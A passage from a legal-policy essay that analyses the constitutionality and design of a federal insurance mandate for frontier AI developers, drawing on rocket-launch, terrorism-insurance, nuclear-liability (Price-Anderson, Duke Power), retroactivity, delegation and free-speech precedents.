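Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the results of both 1981 cases but thought Congress had stretched its power to the "nth degree". He objected to language suggesting that any effect on interstate commerce was enough, when earlier cases had required a substantial one. The Court adopted his stricter test in *Lopez*, the 1995 gun case, but he still listed the regulation of coal mining, upheld in *Hodel*, among the valid uses of the power. An AI mandate based on *Hodel* would therefore rely on a precedent that the modern Court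 has not rejected.

### Rocket launches and modelled losses

The space launch law is the only one of the six that sets the amount case by case, based on an estimate of possible losses. The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* section requires a licensed company to cover the "maximum probable loss" from claims by third parties. The company asks the FAA for this figure, and the agency has 90 days to provide it, according to the eCFR's *Determination of maximum probable loss* section. The FAA then puts the required amount in the licence or a related order.

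For third parties, the FAA looks, roughly, for the largest loss that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of being reached or exceeded. Suppose it estimates that a failed launch has a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring or killing 40 people on the ground. At $3 million per casualty, the value the agency used for many years, the loss would be $120 million before property damage.

The answer depends heavily on such assumptions. The FAA's *CSLCA Section 102 Report to Congress* (2021) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FAA periodically reassess its method and consider using outside experts. Rockets are easier to model than AI because engineers know how much fuel a rocket carries, where it will fly and roughly how many people live below.

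The required cover for third-party claims is capped at $500 million, or at the most that insurers around the world will sell at a reasonable cost if that is less. If losses exceed the required amount, the law provides for the federal government to pay up to $1.5 billion more, adjusted for inflation since 1989. If the rocket with $120 million of cover caused $1 billion of damage, its insurer would pay the first $120 million and the government could pay the other $880 million. Congress would have to appropriate the money, and it has authorised this federal layer only for limited periods. The company is responsible for any losses above the federal layer.

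### Terrorism insurance that nobody has to buy

For terrorism, Congress put the requirement on insurers rather than on the businesses they cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial property policies. Construction projects stalled because lenders insisted on terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *House Committee Advances Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop* (2026). The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 made insurers offer it again. Businesses do not have to buy it, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026).

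In return, the Treasury shares the losses if it certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the covered lines of business, and the government pays 80% of the rest. For example, an insurer with $10 billion in those premiums and $5 billion in insured losses would have a $2 billion deductible. The government would pay $2.4 billion, and the insurer would bear $2.6 billion in all. If the industry's losses exceed $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for the losses above that amount.

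The duty to offer cover is easier to defend constitutionally than a duty to buy it, since it falls on insurers that already sell policies. But it would do less for AI safety, because developers could decline the cover. Lenders made property owners buy terrorism insurance because the buildings secured their loans, whereas an AI developer's investors have no comparable reason to insist on insurance that protects strangers.

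The existing programme probably wouldn't cover an AI accident either. The Treasury can certify only an act that people commit to coerce the public or the government, so an attack by a rogue AI agent with no human behind it would be hard to certify. Even a cyberattack by humans might be hard to cover. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann questions whether a programme designed for physical terrorism could work as a backstop for catastrophic cyberterrorism.

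The programme expires on 31 December 2027. According to APPA, a trade group for public power utilities, the House voted 373–15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034. Senators introduced a companion bill and offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

An expiry date would be more dangerous in an AI mandate than in the federal terrorism insurance programme. When that programme briefly lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. Property owners lost cover but could lawfully keep their buildings open. If Congress missed the deadline to renew a federal backstop for AI and insurers withdrew, a ban on uninsured training would force developers to stop training.

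### How much does long practice prove?

Supporters of an AI mandate can argue that Congress has for decades required dangerous businesses to carry insurance, and that companies have complied without the courts treating these requirements as an unusual use of federal power. This history matters because, in the Supreme Court's 2012 health care case, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a law's novelty is not necessarily fatal, but that a lack of historical precedent can be the most telling sign of a serious constitutional problem. He found no precedent for making people buy a product because they had not bought it, but there are several precedents for a conditional mandate on AI developers.

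However, a long-standing practice can still be unconstitutional. For half a century, Congress passed laws that let one or both of its houses cancel executive branch decisions without a new statute. The Supreme Court held these provisions unconstitutional in 1983, when almost 200 statutes contained one. In the 1944 insurance case, the Court overturned an understanding that had lasted 75 years.

Businesses may also not have challenged these requirements because suing wasn't worth the money or the delay. A coal company that needs only a $500,000 policy would spend more on a constitutional lawsuit than on the premium, and it wants its permit quickly. An AI developer facing a premium of $30 million a year would have a much stronger reason to sue.

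These laws are good evidence that Congress may require companies to prove they can pay claims before entering a dangerous business. They provide little evidence on whether Congress may insist on a private policy and reject a bond or a company's own money. If Congress imposed that requirement on an AI developer such as Alphabet, the company's lawyers could quote Chief Justice Roberts on novelty and point out that even a small coal company may self-insure.

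### Choosing a design for AI

The launch law is the best starting point for setting the amount of insurance. Frontier training runs, like launches, are expensive, planned well in advance and few enough for an agency to examine individually. The agency could set each amount according to what the model can do and how the developer plans to release it, whereas a single minimum would be too low for some models and too high for others. The launch law also limits the requirement to what insurers will sell at a reasonable cost, so under the same limit a shortage of cover would lower the requirement instead of stopping all frontier work.

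There is no agreed way to calculate a one-in-ten-million loss for an AI model. Two competent teams could give answers that differ a thousandfold, and the developer would prefer the lower one. An agency could begin with tiers closer to those for trucking, requiring perhaps $500 million for an ordinary frontier model and $5 billion for one that testers had found capable of attacking critical infrastructure. It could then move to modelled losses, starting with cyberattacks, where insurers have some claims data, and leave less familiar risks in the tiers until the evidence improved.

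The surface mining rule is a better guide than the launch law to how long the cover should last, because a launch ends quickly while a model may stay in use for years. The policy should continue for as long as the developer offers the model, and the insurer should have to warn the regulator before the cover ends.

Congress should probably also keep the self-insurance option, since every law in the table has one, but avoid the mistake in the black lung programme. It could require a developer that self-insured to put the full amount in a trust that could not be spent on anything else. If an insurer offered the same cover for a few million dollars a year, most developers would buy it rather than lock up $5 billion that they wanted for chips. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect their work, even though the law did not require them to buy insurance.

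## The nuclear liability law, damage caps and retroactive charges

The usual model for an AI insurance scheme is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed who pays for accidents at American nuclear power plants since 1957. It requires plant operators to hold insurance, requires all of them to contribute after a large accident at any one plant, and caps the total that victims can recover. An AI version would raise objections that a simpler mandate would not. Victims might oppose the cap, and developers might oppose paying for a rival's accident or for models they released before the law existed.

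Congress first let private companies build reactors in 1954. A major accident was unlikely but could have cost far more than the industry and its insurers could pay, and companies told Congress they would withdraw unless it limited their liability. Insurers were offering about $60 million of cover, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account. The 1957 Act required operators to buy all the insurance available, promised up to $500 million of federal money beyond that, and capped liability for one accident at the combined $560 million.

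### How the Act works now

Under *The Public Health and Welfare* title of the U.S. Code, every commercial reactor licence requires the operator to have "financial protection" against claims from the public. Under *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may suspend or revoke the licence if that protection is inadequate.

Operators of large reactors must provide as much primary cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has raised that amount from $450 million to $500 million per site. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the policies. The commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. At that price, ignoring expenses and investment income, the insurers would break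 even if a site used up its whole policy about once every 450 years.

If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, the operator of each large reactor owes a retrospective premium, which is an equal share of the excess, up to $158,026,000 per reactor. After a $5 billion accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million and operators would pay about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors in the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates that insurance and premiums together could provide $15.5 billion. If claims and legal costs exceed that amount, a 5% surcharge would raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

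Operators pay most of that money only after an accident. Each pays at most about $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full premium would take more than six years. The commission can ask Congress to advance the money, which later premiums would repay with interest. Each operator must show every year that it could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or accounts showing it could raise the cash within three months. If an operator defaults, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property, and eventually revoke its licence.

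The operator's cover also protects anyone else who might be liable. If a faulty valve caused a meltdown, victims could sue the valve's manufacturer, but the operator's insurance and the industry's premiums would pay. Lawyers call this channelling. Because suppliers don't each need their own nuclear policy, insurers can commit all their capacity to the operator's.

After a severe release of radiation, the operator and its insurers also give up most of their legal defences. They cannot argue that the operator was careful or that the victim was careless, and they cannot reject a claim as too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. They can still object that a victim caused the accident on purpose or failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. Congress added these waivers in 1966 because they interfered less with state law than a federal rule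 of strict liability would have.

Finally, the Act caps everyone's combined liability at the total of the two layers and the surcharge. If a court finds that damage might exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress a plan for full compensation. Congress promises to take whatever action it finds necessary and may tax reactor operators to pay for it, but it doesn't guarantee any particular sum.

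A nuclear operator may use its own money for the primary layer, but it must join the retrospective plan either way. This makes the plan a better precedent for compulsory AI insurance than the trucking or mining laws, which let a company avoid buying insurance. It is still an imperfect precedent, because operators have had little reason to challenge a law that also limits what they owe.

The Act also exempts non-profit educational institutions that run reactors for teaching. The government covers claims against them above $250,000, up to $500 million. Congress could do the same for universities that train frontier models. Federal spending would then protect victims, and the AI mandate would not have to cover universities, where the commerce power argument for it is weakest.

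### What the scheme has paid

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The insurance pools had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the pools paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, and that the litigation ended in 2003.

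No accident has exceeded the primary layer, so no operator has paid a retrospective premium. The insurers have shown that they can pay moderate claims quickly, but the retrospective premiums, which supporters of AI proposals most want to copy, are untested. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Critics consider the cap a subsidy because damage could exceed it, while supporters answer that victims get an assured source of money that an ordinary lawsuit might not provide.

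### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes giving frontier developers limited, strict and exclusive liability for Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of chemical or biological weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

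Trout favours strict liability because he thinks developers can usually prevent a catastrophe more cheaply than their customers can. A customer knows less about the model, and has less influence over it as it becomes more autonomous. Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only against the developer, not against the company whose data centre ran the model or the business that used it. This goes further than American nuclear law, which lets victims sue suppliers but makes the operator's insurance pay. Exclusive liability should reduce litigation and stop one disaster from using up several companies' policies. But it would also protect a business that deliberately switched off a model's safeguards, so Congress would need an exception for that.

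The cap is the most controversial part. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one, and that bankruptcy limits what victims can collect anyway. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves and back that liability with insurance. He doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them reduce their activity.

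The first argument is weaker than it looks because an insurer can already restrict its risk by setting a policy limit. A legal cap mostly protects the developer's assets beyond the policy. The argument about care is plausible if the same precautions prevent a $200 billion disaster and a $2 trillion one, but less so for measures that stop a disaster from spreading, such as a way to shut down every copy of a model. If a higher cap made developers scale back their activities, that might be desirable, since part of Shavell's concern about firms with too few assets was that they engage in risky activities too often. Trout replies that frontier AI may benefit many people who don't pay for it, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable.

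His case for compulsory cover rests partly on a "winner's curse". If nobody knows how large a risk is, the developers that underestimate it most will spend the least on safety and move fastest, so they are likely to lead the market. A premium replaces an uncertain future cost with a definite present one, which even an overconfident developer has to pay. This argument applies to rich developers as well as poor ones.

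Trout later estimated that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so a $200 billion cap would leave $180 billion to come from elsewhere. He envisions government reinsurance or indemnity for risks that private insurers cannot cover. If developers had to provide the $180 billion themselves through retrospective premiums, each one's share would depend heavily on how many there were.

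### Six developers instead of 95 reactors

Suppose Congress wanted an AI pool as large as the nuclear one and six developers qualified. The nuclear industry's retrospective premiums, including the surcharge, total 95 × $165.9 million, or about $15.8 billion. Each developer's equal share would be about $2.6 billion. If they paid at the nuclear industry's pace, each would owe about $390 million a year. To cover Trout's remaining $180 billion, each would owe $30 billion.

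One company can own many reactors, which narrows the difference between $165.9 million per reactor and $2.6 billion per developer. A company with 16 reactors would owe about as much as one of the six developers. The largest technology companies could pay $2.6 billion without much trouble, but a start-up that loses money every year might not find a bank willing to guarantee it. Congress could instead divide the bill according to each developer's share of the industry's training computation. A developer with 40% would then owe $6.3 billion, and one with 5% would owe about $790 million.

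A small pool also depends more on each member. If the owner of one reactor fails to pay, the nuclear pool loses about 1% of its retrospective premiums. A pool of six AI developers would lose a sixth if one failed to pay, and the developer most likely to do so is the one whose model caused the disaster. The other five would then have to pay about $3.2 billion each to raise the same $15.8 billion.

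Correlated losses are a deeper problem. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of one developer's yearly losses, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two developers' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If *n* similar developers share all their losses equally, each developer's share has a standard deviation of *σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*).

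With 95 members and unrelated losses, the result is about 0.10*σ*, so pooling removes 90% of the unpredictability. With six members it is 0.41*σ*. If the correlation is 0.5, the result is 0.76*σ* with six members and 0.71*σ* with 95. Adding members therefore helps much less if they can all fail at once, as AI developers might if they relied on similar training methods or the same piece of software. Reactors can share a faulty design too, but an attack that works on one AI model is much easier to repeat than a meltdown.

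The nuclear premium is charged per accident, which makes correlated failures even more expensive. If one flaw let attackers cause a disaster with three developers' models, and this legally counted as three accidents, each of the six developers could owe $7.9 billion. The nuclear regulator may reduce the yearly payments when several accidents happen in one year, but it must collect the difference later. An AI law would need rules for counting accidents, because thousands of copies of one model could each do some of the damage.

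One advantage of a small pool is that each developer would bear more of the cost of its own accident. One of six developers would pay a sixth of the retrospective premium, while a reactor's owner pays only about a ninety-fifth. Each developer would also lose more from a rival's mistake, so it would have more reason to watch its rivals.

At first, the federal government promised most of the money for nuclear accident claims. Congress added the retrospective premium, which operators pay after an accident, in 1975. By 1978, operators would have contributed $5 million for each of 63 reactors, or $315 million, with another $140 million from private insurance and $105 million from the government. As the number of reactors and the size of the premiums grew, operators' contributions replaced the federal share. An AI pool would probably also need federal money at first, and it might continue to need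 it because the number of frontier developers may never grow much.

### The Supreme Court upholds the cap

In the early 1970s Duke Power was building the McGuire nuclear plant in North Carolina and the Catawba plant in South Carolina. The Carolina Environmental Study Group, a labour union and 40 people who lived nearby sued Duke and the federal regulator in 1973. A trial judge held the $560 million cap unconstitutional. The judge thought the cap bore no rational relation to the possible damage, encouraged carelessness, and gave victims nothing in exchange for the damages they lost. The judge also objected that it made victims bear the losses from accidents while everyone else benefited from nuclear power.

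In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, so the challengers had to show that Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally. He thought Congress plainly had not, because companies had said they would not build reactors without a limit on liability. The other three justices would have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was constitutional.

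Burger admitted that any cap would be arbitrary in the sense that nobody knew how bad an accident could be. He accepted $560 million partly because experts thought an accident causing more damage than that was extremely unlikely. A 1975 government study, which the Environmental Protection Agency criticised, had put the chance of an accident causing nearly $14 billion of damage at about one in a billion per reactor each year.

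He also relied on Congress's promise, made in the statute only three years earlier, to "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" after an accident whose damages exceeded the cap. But Burger pointed out that Congress had helped victims of other disasters, including the 1947 fertiliser explosion in Texas City, without promising anything beforehand. On this view, victims could still be compensated beyond the cap because Congress would step in.

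He rejected the claim about carelessness because the cap did not weaken the detailed review that every plant had to pass before it could operate, and because an accident might bankrupt the utility even if its liability to the public was limited.

Burger also thought that victims had received something in return, because they had a guaranteed fund and did not have to prove fault. An expert testified that Duke, one of the country's largest utilities, could pay only about $200 million before it became insolvent. Without the Act, the victims who won their cases first might have taken all of that, leaving nothing for people whose cancers appeared years later. Burger doubted that due process required any substitute for the lost right to sue, but he did not need to decide the question because he considered this substitute reasonable.

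The Court also left open whether a nuclear accident would amount to a government taking of the neighbours' property. Despite the cap, the neighbours could still bring that claim against the United States under a separate statute.

### Would a cap for AI survive?

Courts would probably uphold a cap on AI developers' liability too, because the test is so lenient. But several of the facts that helped Duke Power would not help an AI developer. AI companies are already building frontier models without a cap, so Congress could not say that the industry would disappear without one. It would have to argue that a cap makes compulsory insurance affordable, or encourages developers that would otherwise stay out. Congress also has no widely accepted estimate showing that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely. It has not yet created anything like reactor licensing, although the FRONTIER Act's audits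 and emergency powers would supply some of the oversight that Burger relied on.

Whether victims receive a fair substitute depends on which developer harms them. Suppose an AI disaster causes $100 billion of damage and the law caps liability at $16.3 billion. If the developer could pay only $10 billion, victims would receive $6.3 billion more under the scheme, thanks to the insurance and the pool. But if Alphabet caused the disaster, it could probably pay most or all of the $100 billion, and the cap would cost victims up to $83.7 billion. Burger's comparison with Duke's $200 million would then be an argument against the cap.

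Congress could avoid this problem by capping what the other developers contribute but not what the responsible developer owes. Victims would have the guaranteed pool and could still claim the rest from the responsible developer if it had money left. This would lose some of the predictability Trout wants, but it would be easier to defend in court and would give rich developers more reason to be careful.

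If Congress chose a full cap, it should copy the nuclear law's promise that Congress will act if damage exceeds the cap. One Congress cannot force a later one to spend money, so the promise is mainly political. It would also be less convincing for AI if the damage could run to trillions of dollars. Still, the Court gave the nuclear promise real weight, and omitting it would give challengers an easy way to distinguish the AI law from the nuclear one.

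### Charging companies for the past

If a scheme began in 2027, Congress would have to decide how to treat models that developers had already released. It can clearly require developers to insure their conduct from then on. Charging them for earlier decisions is harder to justify, because they can no longer change those decisions or include the cost in their prices. Courts also assume that a statute does not apply retroactively unless Congress clearly says it does.

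The U.S. Supreme Court's *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co* (1976) is the best precedent for such a charge. The case concerned the federal black lung law, which made coal companies pay benefits to disabled miners, including some who had stopped working before the law took effect. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co*, the companies argued that this retroactive liability violated due process. The Court upheld it as a rational way to spread the cost of the miners' disabilities to those who had profited from their work.

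Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion hesitated to approve retroactive liability as a way to deter or punish bad conduct, because the companies might not have known of the danger and could not change what they had already done. He justified the liability as a way to share costs instead. For an AI model released years ago, Congress would therefore do better to argue that companies that profited from the model should help pay for the harm it causes than to emphasise safety, as supporters of AI insurance usually do. That argument is weaker against a developer that gave its model away, though the developer may have benefited in other ways, such as by attracting engineers and customers.

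The Court reached the opposite result by five votes to four in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Eastern mined coal until 1965, when it moved the business to a subsidiary, and it sold its interest in that subsidiary in 1987. A 1992 law assigned it the health care costs of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it before 1966. Those costs were likely to total $50 million to $100 million.

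Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, considered this an unconstitutional taking of Eastern's property because the charge was large, reached back decades, and fell on a company that had stopped mining before the industry's agreements of the 1970s led miners to expect health benefits for life. Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote against the law. He thought it had not taken any particular property but was so severely retroactive that it violated due process. The four dissenters would have upheld the charge, but they agreed with Kennedy that the takings clause was the wrong test, so five justices rejected the takings argument. Because the five who thought the law unconstitutional did not agree on why, the decision is hard to apply to anything but a similarly extreme law.

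### Models that developers have already released

Suppose a developer released a model's weights in 2025, Congress passed the insurance law in 2027, and attackers used the model to cause a disaster in 2028. Making the developer strictly liable would change the consequences of its 2025 decision, but the law would probably survive because the case looks much more like *Usery* than *Eastern Enterprises*. The harm came after the law, the release was only a few years earlier, and the developer's own model was involved. Existing tort law might have made the developer pay anyway, so the new liability should not be a complete surprise.

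The law is easier to defend if the developer still offers the model through its own servers. Each new sale happens after the law takes effect, and the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it does not want to buy insurance.

A charge for damage that happened before the law would be harder to defend. Congress might, for example, make OpenAI pay into a new fund for the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. *Usery* would still support the charge, since the miners' illnesses also came from past work. But the fund could not have influenced what OpenAI did in July, and a charge aimed at one company for one incident might look like punishment. Leaving such damage to the ordinary courts would be safer.

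Charging one developer for another's old model is the hardest part to defend. Suppose a model that company A released in 2025 causes a disaster in 2028, and the pool bills company B $2.6 billion. Company B didn't build the model, earn money from it or have any say in its release. It could quote O'Connor's objection that the law had made Eastern pay for a problem it did not cause.

The 1975 change to the nuclear law is a helpful precedent because Congress imposed the retrospective premium on existing reactors, including for accidents at other companies' plants. However, the premium applied only to future accidents, and *Duke Power* did not decide whether an operator could object to paying. If the AI law gave Company B time to leave the industry before its duty to contribute began, Company B could choose to stay and accept the pool's future costs in exchange for the right to keep training frontier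 models, much as a reactor operator does.

Congress could strengthen the law further by excluding old models from the shared pool. The company that released each one would insure it separately for a limited period, for an amount based on how widely the model was still used and what damage it could do. Less money would then be available to compensate victims of older models, so the government might need to cover the difference until those models fell out of use.

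## Delegation, free speech, state officials and presidential action

A developer that lost a commerce power challenge could still argue that the mandate gives public power to private insurers or burdens free speech. Either the developer or a state could object if the law made state insurance commissioners enforce it. Congress can answer most of these objections by drafting the law carefully. A president acting without Congress would find it harder to defend the mandate, because no existing statute clearly allows it.

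### Do insurers become regulators?

Suppose Congress bans uninsured frontier training, and the one willing insurer will cover a developer only if it delays its next model by six months. The developer cannot lawfully train without the policy, so the insurer's business decision has the same effect as a government order.

The developer would cite *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half of its miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind every producer. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave private people power over businesses whose interests might be opposed to their own.

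An older case resembles insurance more closely. In 1928 the Court struck down a Seattle rule that let a trust build a larger home for the elderly poor only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. It objected that the neighbours could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons and that nobody could review their decision. An insurer might similarly refuse a developer because it misunderstood the technology or had already sold as much AI cover as it wanted.

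The government's best recent precedent is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves the percentage, which is based on financial projections by a private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company. The full Fifth Circuit had called the contributions a "misbegotten tax", according to SCOTUSblog, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3.

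Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025) separates the challengers' objection that Congress had given legislative power to an agency from their objection that a private company had ended up with government power. The ruling on the first objection supports an AI insurance mandate considerably. The Court accepted a law that told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount and listed the factors the agency had to consider, so Congress could probably tell an agency to require as much coverage as insurers will sell on reasonable terms.

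The ruling on the second helps less. According to HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test* (2025), the Court relied on the company being "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, which remained "the final authority". SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) describes the company's role as giving non-binding advice. An insurer's refusal to sell a policy is a decision, not advice, and officials can overrule it only if the statute lets them.

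The government could also answer that insurers wouldn't be exercising public power. Congress would make the rule, and insurers would decide only whether to do business with a particular customer, as they do with drivers. In 1939 the Court upheld a law that required federal tobacco inspection at a market only if two-thirds of the voting growers approved. Congress had written the rule and made the growers' approval a condition of applying it. This argument is convincing if several insurers compete for developers' business, but much weaker if a single pool writes every policy, as American Nuclear Insurers does for reactors.

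Four design features would help:

- **Government minimums.** If an agency decides how much cover developers need and for which harms, insurers are not writing the law. This doesn't help a developer that no insurer will accept.
- **A choice of insurers.** A developer that dislikes one insurer's six-month delay can ask another, which might accept a higher premium instead.
- **A public insurer of last resort.** States already arrange cover for drivers whom ordinary insurers reject. A federal version would mean that no private company could keep a developer out of the business.
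- **An appeal.** A developer could ask an official to review a refusal or cancellation, which would bring the scheme closer to the one in *Consumers' Research*.

A public insurer and a right to appeal to an official could both weaken the safety case for insurance. If private insurers quoted a developer $60 million because its safeguards were poor, and the public insurer charged everyone $30 million, the least careful developers would all buy public cover. The public insurer should therefore charge more than the private market and set its own safety conditions. An official who hears appeals would need the expertise to second-guess insurers, which Weil hoped the government could do without. Congress could limit the official to checking whether the insurer had evidence for its decision and had treated similar developers alike.

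A mutual insurer owned by developers would be the design most vulnerable to a delegation challenge. If the insurer turned away a start-up, the start-up's competitors would in effect have barred it from training a model, which is very close to what the Court condemned in *Carter Coal*. A mandate that relied on such an insurer would need to give rejected developers a right of appeal and another source of cover.

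Anthropic's draft bill shows another way to divide authority between private parties and the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, private evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, but only a federal judge could suspend the model. An insurance law could likewise let an insurer give notice of cancellation but require the policy to stay in force until an official or judge ruled. The insurer would have to carry a risk it no longer wanted, perhaps for 90 days, and would include that possibility in the initial premium.

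### Is building a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment would help developers most when they publish a model. In the 1990s the government used export rules to restrict encryption software, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling still left code open to regulation. Hoefer (2026) says in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the policy debates after the encryption lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code.

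Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or a set of instructions, although researchers do learn from studying them. A model's text output looks more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech it is. In 2025, the judge in the *Garcia* case against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

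The Supreme Court has protected the steps that lead to speech, and that protection might cover AI training, even though training happens before anything is published and so looks like conduct. In 1983 the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publishers used, because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few publishers. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth of paper and ink each year. Only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. A developer could argue that computing power is equivalent to paper and ink, and that an insurance mandate for six companies also singles out a few large speakers.

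The insurance mandate differs from Minnesota's ink tax in why it applies to so few companies. Minnesota had no safety reason to single out large newspapers, but Congress would be choosing developers by the damage their models might do, and paying the victims of a cyberattack has nothing to do with suppressing ideas. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws like this, which requires that the law serve an important government interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A mandate to insure against cyberattacks, weapons and physical damage would probably pass.

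Risk-based premiums could cause more trouble under the First Amendment. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), a Georgia county charged up to $1,000 a day for a parade permit and let an official adjust the fee to reflect the cost of keeping order. The Court struck down the ordinance because the official would have to consider what the marchers were saying and how angrily others would react. If an AI mandate covered defamation or offensive output, insurers would charge more for models that discussed controversial subjects, and the government would be forcing developers to pay those higher premiums. Congress can mostly avoid this problem by leaving such harms out of the compulsory coverage.

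Courts also consider whether speakers can get the required insurance. In the 1970s, Skokie, Illinois, required marchers to hold $300,000 of public liability insurance. A neo-Nazi group could not obtain it, and federal courts would not let the village enforce the requirement against the group. A developer that no insurer would cover could cite this case, which is another reason to include a public insurer.

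### San Jose's gun insurance ordinance

The closest modern test of compulsory insurance for a protected activity comes from San Jose, California, which approved an ordinance in 2022 requiring gun owners to hold a homeowner's, renter's or gun liability policy covering accidental shootings. The ordinance also required them to pay an annual fee, provisionally $25, to a non-profit that the city would choose. Gun owners and taxpayer groups sued.

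In *National Association for Gun Rights v. City of San Jose* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the challenge to the city's insurance requirement for gun owners. Judge Beth Labson Freeman thought the Second Amendment's text did not protect a right to keep a gun without insuring against accidents. She stressed that an uninsured owner risked only a fine, since the city had no power to take the gun.

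The judge also found a historical precedent, which the Supreme Court requires for laws that burden the right to bear arms. In the mid-nineteenth century, some states made people post a bond before carrying weapons if there was reasonable cause to fear that they would hurt someone. The challengers objected that those laws applied only after an accusation, while San Jose's applied to everyone. She answered that an insurer would assess each owner's risk, so a careful owner might pay very little. She cited an estimate of about $20 a year and noted that ordinary home insurance might satisfy the ordinance.

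The challengers quoted *Murdock v. Pennsylvania*, a 1943 First Amendment case, for the rule that a government may not charge people for enjoying a constitutional right. Judge Freeman replied that the Supreme Court had accepted gun-permit fees that were not "exorbitant", and that other courts had upheld fees of up to $340. She did not decide the free speech claim, which concerned only the fee, because nobody yet knew what the non-profit would do with the money.

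On 20 September 2024, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the taxpayer association's suit for lack of jurisdiction in a nonprecedential opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Challenge to San Jose Gun Liability Insurance Law Axed on Appeal* (2024). The association had appealed over the fee, according to *San Jose's Insane Insurance Requirement No Longer Facing Legal Challenges* (2024), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms. The trial judge's reasoning on insurance is therefore persuasive authority at most, even in California.

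New Jersey's requirement that people hold $300,000 of liability insurance to carry a gun in public fared worse. A three-judge panel of the Third Circuit left an order blocking it in place in September 2025, as Insurance Journal's *New Jersey’s Ban on Guns in Sensitive Places Upheld* (2025) reported. According to CaseMine's summary, the panel found no historical tradition of imposing a blanket financial condition on the right to bear arms in advance. But the panel's opinion is no longer precedent, because the full court vacated it in December (News2A, *Third Circuit Votes to Rehear New Jersey Carry-Killer Case, Koons v. Platkin*, 2025). The full court heard the case on 11 February 2026, as Halbrook (2026) describes in *New Jersey’s “Sensitive Places” Argued in 3rd Circuit En Banc*.

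An AI mandate would resemble New Jersey's rule more than San Jose's, because uninsured developers could not train. A ban on uninsured training is the safest design under the 2012 health care ruling, because it regulates an activity, but it is riskier if a court treats that activity as protected speech. A tax, like San Jose's fine, would be less restrictive because uninsured developers could still publish, though *Murdock* and the Minnesota case show that a charge can also be unconstitutional.

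The size of the premium also matters. A judge who was untroubled by a premium of $20 a year might object to one of $30 million, at least for a small laboratory that publishes its models for free, though it would be a minor obstacle for a company that spends billions on each model. Gun cases are also an imperfect guide because courts don't usually decide free speech cases by looking for a comparable nineteenth-century law.

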